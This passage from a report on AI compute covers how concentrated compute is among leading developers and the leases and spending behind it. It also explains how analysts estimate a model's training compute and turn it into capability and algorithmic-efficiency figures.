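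Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms in a market. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. The table gives the index twice, first using each developer's share of the five developers' combined total, then using its share of the 16 million.

| Developer | Share among the five | Squared | Share of 16 million | Squared |
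|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28.4% | 809 | 10.9% | 119 |
| Google DeepMind | 25.8% | 668 | 9.9% | 98 |
| Anthropic | 19.4% | 377 | 7.4% | 55 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 16.3% | 264 | 6.2% | 39 |
| SpaceXAI | 10.0% | 101 | 3.8% | 15 |
| Total | 100% | about 2,200 | 38% | about 325 |

Most of the 2,200 comes from counting only five firms, because the index for any five firms is at least 2,000. The 325 is a minimum for the world because it omits the users who hold the remaining 9.9 million H100e. Thousands of small users would add almost nothing to the index, while ten users with about a million H100e each would add about 380, bringing the total to roughly 700. Even then, quoting 2,200 as the concentration of the world's AI compute would overstate it by a factor of three.

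The index is higher for ownership, at least about 1,150. Google's 25% share contributes 625 (25 squared), and Meta's 10% share contributes 100. The five hyperscalers together held 71%, which leaves 36 percentage points for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Those three contribute at least 432, the total if their shares were equal.

### Which developers can be ranked

The 90% intervals overlap for seven of the ten pairs among the five developers. SpaceXAI's interval does not overlap with OpenAI's, DeepMind's or Anthropic's.

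Two developers can sometimes be ranked even when their intervals overlap, because the order changes only if the higher estimate is too high and the lower one too low by enough to close the gap. The next table shows the approximate probability that the developer with the higher median actually had more compute. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that each estimate is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale.

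| Higher median | Lower median | Chance that the order is right |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Google DeepMind | 62% |
| Anthropic | Meta | 68% |
| Google DeepMind | Anthropic | 79% |
| Google DeepMind | Meta | 87% |
| OpenAI | Anthropic | 92% |
| Meta | SpaceXAI | 94% |
| OpenAI | Meta | 95% |

This evidence is too weak to rank OpenAI against DeepMind, or Anthropic against Meta. DeepMind was probably ahead of Anthropic, but there is a one-in-five chance that it wasn't, which is too high for a decision that depends on the order.

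The chance that OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic is probably higher than 92%, because the errors in the two estimates are not independent. Epoch AI uses the same power consumption figures for Nvidia's chips in both, so if those figures are wrong, both estimates move in the same direction and their order is likely to stay the same. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that OpenAI had more compute, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money by the end of 2025.

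### What a developer's total hides

Two developers with the same total compute can use it differently. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development, including training, and half for inference for its users. Anthropic's research share seems to be larger. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from Anthropic's share prospectus that at least 66% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use, and at most 27% on serving paying customers. If Anthropic had divided its fleet this way at the end of 2025, it would have had about 790,000 H100e for research and internal use, against OpenAI's 870,000 for research. OpenAI's lead would then be about 11%, compared with 46% in total compute.

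These divisions can change quickly. Anthropic describes its compute as a single resource shared by all its work, and says that customers want more than it can supply. The share used to serve customers therefore partly reflects how much Anthropic chose to keep for research.

Research compute is also much larger than the compute in any one training run. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. The largest run Meta disclosed in 2025, for a model it never released, used 32,000 H100s. Meta owned more than 700,000 H100e at the end of 2024, so anyone inferring the run's size from the fleet's would have overestimated it by a factor of more than 20.

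Meta uses a large part of its fleet for recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see, rather than for frontier work. Some analysts thought in mid-2025 that these systems took 50–60% of the company's chips. Epoch AI assumes that Meta's frontier lab had 52% of the 1.7 million H100e in operation, with a range of 33% to about 80%. That range alone means the lab could have had between 570,000 and 1.4 million H100e, not counting any chips it rents.

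The totals also differ in whether they include chips that cloud companies use to sell access to a developer's models. Anthropic pays for the chips on which Amazon, Google and Microsoft run its models for their own customers, so the estimate for Anthropic includes them. OpenAI did not pay for the chips Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models to Microsoft's customers, and the estimate for OpenAI probably leaves them out. Adding them could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%, to about 2.2 million H100e.

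### Leases between rivals

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic through SpaceXAI. Epoch AI puts the site at about 280,000 H100e, almost a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The original agreement also covered part of Colossus 2 and cost $1.25 billion a month. By mid-2026 SpaceX owned about 1.4 million H100e, but SpaceXAI could use only about 1.1 million of them. Adding SpaceX's fleet to Anthropic's total would count Colossus 1 twice.

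The arrangement has since grown, and Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's payments to SpaceX will reach about $3.1 billion a month when SpaceX delivers the full capacity, which it expects to do in December 2026. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, or about 280,000 H100e, which comes to $4.50 per H100e an hour. At that price, Anthropic's $3.1 billion a month would rent about 940,000 H100e. At the $1.30 to $1.60 an hour that long contracts cost in 2025, it would rent around three million, about twice as many as SpaceX owned in mid-2026. Analysts who convert spending into chips can catch the error of using an outdated price by comparing their estimate with what the supplier owns.

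A firm can also lose leased compute quickly. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that either side can give 90 days' notice to end one of Anthropic's SpaceX agreements starting in January 2027, and the other starting in March, so Anthropic could lose all of its SpaceX capacity by the end of May. Anthropic's main suppliers also compete with it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* notes that Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and offer their own.

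### Spending in 2026

The estimates for December 2025 are out of date. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Since a dollar buys more compute each year, Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to more than triple.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. It spent $5.6 billion of this in the second quarter, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. At the second-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend about $22 billion a year, less than half of OpenAI's plan. But the SpaceX leases alone would add up to $37 billion a year at full price. The two developers may therefore be much closer at the end of 2026 than a year earlier.

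Press reports also give totals for Anthropic's future commitments, but these are poor evidence of its compute. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites one estimate of at least $518 billion, from an earlier, confidential version of the prospectus, and another of up to $807 billion, which combines firm commitments with spending that may never happen. The public version of the prospectus leaves the company's own total blank. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that $213.8 billion of the commitments either can be cancelled by Anthropic or a supplier or depend on a supplier's financing, sites or permits.

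### How long developers can outgrow the world

OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI uses these rates in a simple projection. It assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

| Years from the start | Share of the two developers |
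|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 5 | 84% |

They would reach 100% after about five and a half years, so at least one of the two growth rates has to change before then. If the compute used by all five developers grew fourfold a year from their 38% share, they would use all of the world's compute in a little over three years.

The result depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates. If the two developers grew 3.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, their share would double in four and a half years, compared with two and a half in Epoch AI's example. Epoch AI says there is too little data to establish a trend. The rates also affect each other, because orders from OpenAI and Anthropic are one reason the world total is growing so fast.

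When developers use most of the world's compute, they can add more only about as fast as the industry builds it. Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold growth would then require AI capex to more than double every year, even though chips become about 30% more cost-effective annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, two doublings would bring capex to $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks growth on that scale is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

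Capex is growing more slowly than that. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 as a whole. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that hyperscalers will spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, about 60% more than the 2026 plan if it covers the same four companies. Supply can also limit spending. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

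Frontier development would continue even if compute growth slowed. With flat spending, companies would still add chips for years, and each new generation of chips would do more work for the same money. But a developer would have to get more of its additional compute from chips that other firms use today, including those running recommender systems and smaller developers' models.

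## Estimating the compute that trained a model

A developer's chips set only an upper limit on the compute it could have used to train a model. To estimate the compute behind one model, analysts either count the operations its design requires or estimate how many the chips performed during training. Few developers publish enough information for both methods, but the Chinese company DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024.

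### Both methods on one model

The architecture method uses the rule of thumb from the first section:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. When a token passes through the model, each active parameter takes part in two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter.

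DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that much of its network is divided into parts called experts and each token passes through only a few of them. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The estimated pre-training compute is therefore 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

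The hardware method multiplies chip-hours by peak speed and utilisation. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips but about the same peak speed, 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit numbers. At that speed, the chips would have done 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The architecture count is 35% of this, which implies a utilisation of about 35%.

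An analyst who knew only the chip-hours would have to assume a utilisation rate. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its model database, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs, which would put DeepSeek-V3 between 2.8 and 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because that avoids assuming a utilisation rate. Choosing the wrong number format can cause a larger error. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, but an analyst who applied the usual 30–50% to the H800's peak 8-bit speed would get 5.7 to 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about two to three times the architecture count.

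*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) later reported DeepSeek's own measurements. Utilisation was 38.9% or 43.7% of the 16-bit peak, depending on how the company counted the operations in attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others. At those rates, the same chip-hours give 3.7 or 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule of thumb leaves out part of the work in attention, which probably explains most of the gap between its estimate and these totals. The choice of convention can therefore change the total by about a quarter, even for an unusually well-documented model.

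The agreement between the two methods is also weaker evidence than it looks. The published chip-hours are exactly 180,000 per trillion tokens for 14.8 trillion tokens, so DeepSeek may have calculated them from the training speed instead of recording them separately. If the company had understated tokens and chip-hours by the same factor, the two methods would still agree. The comparison is more useful for catching honest mistakes, such as a wrong parameter count.

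### Newer open-weight models

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so outsiders can check N by inspecting the files, but they have to take the developer's word for D. The next table applies the architecture method to DeepSeek-V3 and three models from 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the figures for the two V4 models, and *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) gives those for Trinity Large, a model made by the American company Arcee AI. The last column shows the result of using total parameters by mistake.

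| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | With total parameters (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 400 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 5.5 × 10²⁵ |
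| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |

The mistake overstates DeepSeek-V3's compute 18-fold and V4-Pro's 33-fold. Smaller differences in how developers count parameters matter much less. For example, *GLM-5* (2026) reports 40 billion active parameters, excluding the output layer, which computes a score for each possible next token. The layer's dimensions imply that it has about one billion parameters, so leaving it out lowers the estimate by about 2%.

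The figure for V4-Pro is probably somewhat low because the formula omits the part of attention compute that grows with passage length. DeepSeek trained the model on passages of up to a million tokens, though it limited this growth by having the model attend to only part of the text.

Mixture-of-experts models also make utilisation harder to guess. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compared small models matched for size, languages and length of training. Those with 32 experts took a median of 1.69 times as many chip-hours as those with one. If the matched models performed the same number of operations, an analyst who assumed equal utilisation would overestimate the 32-expert models' operations by 69%.

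Such penalties can change with scale, so utilisation measured on small models is a poor guide to utilisation on large ones. In *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, a model with a newer attention design took 1.5 times as long to train as a conventional one at 100 million parameters, but only 1.17 times as long at a billion.

### What belongs in the total

After pre-training comes post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems. Part of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and software adjusts it according to how well it did. DeepSeek reported 5,000 chip-hours of post-training for DeepSeek-V3, or 0.2% of the total. But this stage also used distillation from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and the figure covers only DeepSeek-V3's own training.

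Reinforcement learning needs a different formula. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts three steps for each token in the model's attempts: generating it, evaluating it with a reference copy of the model, and updating the parameters. The first two take about 2N operations each and the third about 6N, totaling 10N. Applying the usual 6N to these tokens would miss 40% of the compute.

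Suppose a developer gives a model the size of V4-Pro a million problems and has it write 16 answers of 10,000 tokens to each. That comes to 160 billion tokens and 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. With answers of 100,000 tokens, which are plausible for long programming tasks, the share rises to 8%. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models for V4, in areas such as mathematics and programming, then distilled them into one. If ten specialists were each trained with answers this long, together they would have used about 80% as much compute as pre-training.

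How to count these teachers is a matter of convention. They started from the same pre-trained model, so adding up the full training compute of each would count one pre-training run more than ten times and bring V4-Pro's total to about 10²⁶ FLOP. It makes more sense to count the shared run once and add each teacher's further training. Whether to include the teacher matters even more when it is a separate model. In a 2025 article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model trained with 3% of its teacher's compute. Including the teacher would make DistilBERT's total more than 30 times larger.

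The article names two other uses of compute that the usual totals miss:

- **Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this text took compute equal to about 25% of the pre-training budget, though the article calls this an extreme case.
- **Reward models.** These separate models score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Training one can require millions of sample answers, and the quality of its scores largely determines what the main model learns.

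Epoch AI's estimates add pre-training and post-training compute with equal weight and exclude compute used to generate synthetic data. They include the pre-training of any model the developer built on, but the database lists fine-tuning compute in a separate column. Laws also differ on which compute to include.

Published comparisons can mix several conventions. In one chart, *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, counts only the last trillion tokens for one competitor and a single training stage for another. It assumes the Qwen3.5 models were trained on as many tokens as an earlier generation, and it leaves out reinforcement learning for its own model. The report explains these choices in notes, but anyone who copies the points from the chart will be comparing different quantities.

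*Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) gives a total of 7.8 × 10²¹ FLOP for training a model to operate computers, a third of it for reinforcement learning. The total leaves out the pre-training of the four-billion-parameter model it started from. If that pre-training used ten trillion tokens, it took about 30 times as much compute as the reported total.

Failed runs and experiments do not directly improve the finished parameters, but the developer could not have chosen its methods without them. DeepSeek's well-known cost of $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3 is 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed $2 each, and the company stated that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

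Few developers publish how much compute this exclusion leaves out, but *LinMix* gives figures for a small academic project. The experiments it reports took about 34,000 chip-hours, and preliminary work and failed jobs brought the total to about 51,000. Each of its largest models took 1,700 chip-hours, or 3% of the total. The share will differ at a large company, but experiments also took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

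To judge what a model can do, readers need the total compute that shaped its parameters, including the compute used for its teacher models and training data. They also need to count experiments when judging how much compute another developer would need to produce such a model from scratch. They can't make either judgement from a total if the source doesn't list the stages it covers.

### Reasoning training and the value of an operation

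Even a complete total of training compute gives every operation the same weight. The article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy writers argues that this is misleading for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. It compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, the company's o1 reasoning model at a high setting.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-high |
|---|---|---|
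| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 48% | 77% |
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 50% | 95% |

The article estimates that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same amount of further pre-training would have barely changed the scores. Scaling laws support the second estimate, since 10% more compute lowers the loss by about 0.5% with Kaplan and colleagues' exponent.

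The comparison has serious weaknesses, some of which the article acknowledges. OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, and the 10% figure is a guess, because OpenAI has not published o1's training compute. o1-high also uses more compute for each answer, so training did not produce the whole gain. Google DeepMind, whose staff co-wrote the article, is among the developers that compute-based rules would affect.

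DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a second example, with better data. Reinforcement learning raised its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth of the compute used to pre-train its base model. Both examples come from mathematics and science, where software can easily check answers, so they do not show that reasoning training is equally efficient for other abilities.

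The article also reports that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning compute that started at 10% of pre-training compute would catch up within about half a year. An estimate based only on parameters and pre-training tokens could therefore miss half or more of the compute used to train a recent reasoning model. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) sees this shift as a threat to laws that rely on pre-training compute.

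### A better model with a smaller count

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer.

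Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to new post-training methods. Until late 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The new methods meant they could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, pre-training costs fall from $200 million to $20 million while post-training costs stay at $2 million, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between tests.

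Epoch AI thinks OpenAI also lacked the time to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, because larger models need longer experiments and Anthropic's models were already ahead in programming. Suitable training tasks were scarce too.

The smaller count applies only to the final training run. Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. That money also paid for other models, so the increase is only indirect evidence about GPT-5.

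GPT-5 fits a wider pattern. Epoch AI found that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Over the same period, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, or more than 50-fold in total. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat its competitors' best models. Ranking the leading models of this period by training compute would often have given the wrong order of capability.

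Epoch AI expected the gap to be temporary. While post-training was a small part of total training compute, expanding it added little to the total, but once it is as large as pre-training, tripling it doubles the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

### Estimating a model without disclosure

OpenAI's releases now tell outsiders much less about training compute. In 2020 the company stated that its largest ImageGPT model took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on one Nvidia V100 chip to train. With a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30%, this gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. For GPT-4, released in 2023, Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that training GPT-4.5 needed more than one cluster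 and that the team was "aiming for another 10x jump". He did not give a number of chips or operations.

The best-documented models are now often not the most capable. DeepSeek published V4-Pro's parameter and token counts, but by its own assessment the model was three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning.

If a developer doesn't disclose a model's training compute, an analyst can estimate it from the size of the developer's chip fleet. OpenAI had an estimated 870,000 H100e for research at the end of 2025. Using all of them for 90 days at 16-bit speeds and 35% utilisation would give 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A single run would normally get only part of the fleet, and the largest run Meta disclosed in 2025 used less than 5% of its chips. If OpenAI gave a run 5% to 20% of its research chips for 60 to 180 days, at 30% to 50% utilisation, the run would use between 7 × 10²⁵ and 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.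 That is a 20-fold range, even without counting uncertainty about the size of the fleet or the number format.

A model's price is a clue to its size, because generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter. *GPT 4.5* lists prices 10 to 15 times those of GPT-4o. If OpenAI's profit margins and hardware were similar for both, GPT-4.5 would have roughly 10 to 15 times as many active parameters. To estimate training compute, an analyst would still have to guess the number of training tokens.

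Epoch AI also estimates a model's undisclosed training compute from its test results. It takes other models whose compute is known, fits a curve relating compute to scores on each test, and finds the compute that would match the scores of the model in question. For leading language models of 2024, it used only reference models that were about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 or more efficient.

This method assumes that the new model's developer turned compute into performance about as efficiently as the others did. It would probably reverse the order of GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 by training compute, because GPT-5 scores better on many tests. The estimates also can't be used as evidence that compute predicts capability, since the method assumes it. Epoch AI labels such estimates so that researchers can exclude them.

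Epoch AI's database gives each model one of three confidence levels, with 90% intervals of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. GPT-4 has the least certain level, "Speculative", so the interval around the first section's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP runs from about 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶. Epoch bases the level on whichever of a model's compute, parameter count and data size is least certain, so the compute estimate may be more certain than the level suggests.

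The next table shows how often two estimates would put models in the right order, assuming independent errors that are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale.

| Confidence level | 90% interval | Right order if estimates differ 2-fold | Right order if estimates differ 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3-fold either way | 77% | 99% |
| Likely | 10-fold either way | 64% | 88% |
| Speculative | 31-fold either way | 59% | 78% |

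When the training compute estimates for two closed models differ by a factor of two, ranking the models by those estimates is little better than chance. Evidence that compares the models directly can be more reliable. For example, Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 very likely used more training compute than GPT-5, although it describes the exact numbers for both as uncertain.

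## Converting compute into capability

Even an exact figure for training compute doesn't show how capable a model is. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, and that Alibaba used 4.8 × 10²⁴ for a Qwen3 reasoning model released that July. Yet the gap between their test results was more than half the gap between GPT-4's and GPT-5's.

Analysts try to correct for differences in methods by using effective compute, which multiplies training compute by the efficiency gained since a reference date. To estimate that gain, they need a scale that covers models from different years, and they have to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute.

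### Putting models on one scale

Most tests can compare models over only a few years. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 solved 92% of the school problems in GSM8K but 1% of those in OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates a difficult high-school competition. GPT-5 solved 91% of the competition problems. GSM8K is too easy to measure the gap between the two models, and OTIS Mock AIME is too hard to show what GPT-4 could do.

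Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They assume that each model has a single capability S, and that each test has a difficulty D and a slope a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(S − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Software finds the values that best reproduce all the scores, so two models that took different tests can still be compared through other models that took both tests. The scale has no natural zero, so the researchers gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 is rated 1.60 and GPT-5 2.65, for expected WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

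The combined score also predicts results from a different kind of measurement. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The combined score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of this horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single tests.

Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On this scale, one unit in the paper equals about 24 ECI points. When the index launched, an increase of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

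A single number hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better on a programming test than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test with images. ECI also becomes less precise as models approach perfect scores. In a simple model of this problem, the LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* calculates that a score of 50% on a very hard mathematics test determines a model's ECI to within 0.75 points, but a score of 95% determines it only to within 4 points.

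ECI scores also change when Epoch AI adds data and refits the index. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 140.5 in one edition and 143.1 in a later one, although the model had not changed. In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of one best fit. Epoch AI says this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. It is best to compare two models using scores from the same edition, because a revision can move a score by more than the gap between two leading models.

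### From scores to an efficiency rate

Ho and colleagues assume that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute F:

S = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the benefit of additional compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb, a developer can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute.

To estimate k, the researchers needed models that differed in compute but not in methods. They had enough data for three families of Meta's Llama models, and the average k across them was 0.168. Using that value, they found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of about six each year.

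| Family used to estimate k | k | Efficiency gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2–10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1–10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7–50× |

With a smaller k, compute explains less of the improvement over time, so the calculation attributes more of it to methods. Each family has only four models, so the sixfold rate depends on twelve models from one company. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to leave it out.

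Ten times the training compute adds about 9 ECI points, or between 7 and 11 depending on the model family. Better methods add about 7 points a year. The best models improved by about 13 points a year, so larger training runs contributed the other 6 or so.

These averages can be far off for individual models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 120 times as much training compute as Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released four months later. The formula would put Grok 4 about 19 points ahead, or about 17 after adjusting for its earlier date, but it was only 2 points ahead. The compute estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also describes the model as probably inefficient for its size.

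### Three to sixty times a year

The usual estimate of algorithmic progress is lower. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted scaling laws with a time trend to language models' errors in predicting text, and found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses this figure. Barnett's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has published a much higher estimate of 16 to 60 times a year. However, that estimate is for catch-up, the fall in the compute needed to match a level that some model has already reached.

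The next table shows what these rates imply for a model that originally took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The last column uses the first section's cluster of 20,000 H100s at 30% utilisation, which would take 195 days to complete the original run.

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed three years later (FLOP) | Time on the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 7 days |
| 6× | 4.6 × 10²³ | 22 hours |
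| 16× | 2.4 × 10²² | 68 minutes |
| 60× | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 78 seconds |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of 8,000. Matching the old model would still take a company or a well-funded laboratory at the lowest rate, but almost anyone who could rent a few chips for a couple of weeks could do it at the highest.

A rate of 60 is hard to believe over three years, because it would let a developer reproduce a model of 10²⁶ FLOP with about a thousandth of the compute DeepMind used for Gopher in 2021. High catch-up rates probably describe short periods in which followers adopt a known improvement.

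Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the assumptions behind estimates of algorithmic progress could change them nearly tenfold. It also suggests that better data may account for most of the improvement, which would make "algorithmic progress" a misleading name. This matters for forecasts because a lagging developer can usually read about a new algorithm more easily than it can obtain a rival's training data.

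### Why catch-up looks faster

To predict how good a leader's next model will be, an analyst needs to know how much advances in methods improve the best models. Predicting when others will match today's best model requires a separate measure, the catch-up rate, because followers know that the goal is achievable, can copy published methods and can train on the leader's outputs.

Catch-up estimates also depend heavily on which models the analyst compares. In each of the following pairs, the later model's ECI score is at least as high as the earlier model's. The compute and ECI figures come from Epoch AI.

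| Earlier model | Later model | Reduction in compute | Time between them | Implied rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (ECI 126) | Gemma 3 27B (131) | 9× | 2 years | 3× |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) | DeepSeek-V3 (133) | 8× | 6 months | about 60× |
| Grok 4 (147) | Kimi K2.5 (148) | 86× | 7 months | about 3,000× |

The first rate is probably too low, because Gemma 3 clearly exceeded GPT-4's score and another model may have matched that score earlier or with less compute. The second relies on a speculative estimate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's compute. If Anthropic had used a third of that amount, the implied rate would fall from about 60 to 7. The third is so high mainly because Grok 4 used a lot of compute for its level.

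Ho and colleagues found a smaller difference of the same kind. Efficiency improved about 6-fold a year among the most capable models, and about 9-fold (with estimates from 3 to 40) among the models that used their compute most efficiently, regardless of capability.

### Gains that depend on scale

Using a single annual rate means assuming that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Ho and colleagues make this assumption because they have too little data to test it. Epoch AI reports recent evidence against it. Much of the measured gain may come from a few changes, including the Transformer, that help more as training compute grows.

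Suppose a new method doubles training efficiency at 10²¹ FLOP, and that gain grows tenfold for every 10,000-fold increase in compute. The method would make training about 11 times as efficient at 10²⁴ FLOP and 20 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer with ten times its rival's training compute would have about 18 times the effective compute, even though both used the same method.

Algorithmic gains that grow with scale make it harder for smaller developers to catch up by copying frontier methods. They also make small experiments a poor guide to the frontier, because a method that has little effect in an academic laboratory may matter a great deal in a run thousands of times larger. An analyst who applies a rate of algorithmic progress measured on small models to a frontier model could therefore underestimate its effective compute.

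### The compute that new methods need

If developers need a lot of compute to find better methods, a lead in chips should also produce a lead in efficiency. Barnett added up the compute for the experiments in the papers that introduced 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training compute, often because they performed the same mathematics more efficiently, although testing them could still require many chips.

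Barnett then asked how many of these innovations researchers could have developed under a strict compute limit. A cap at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, and so would a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress much in rival countries.

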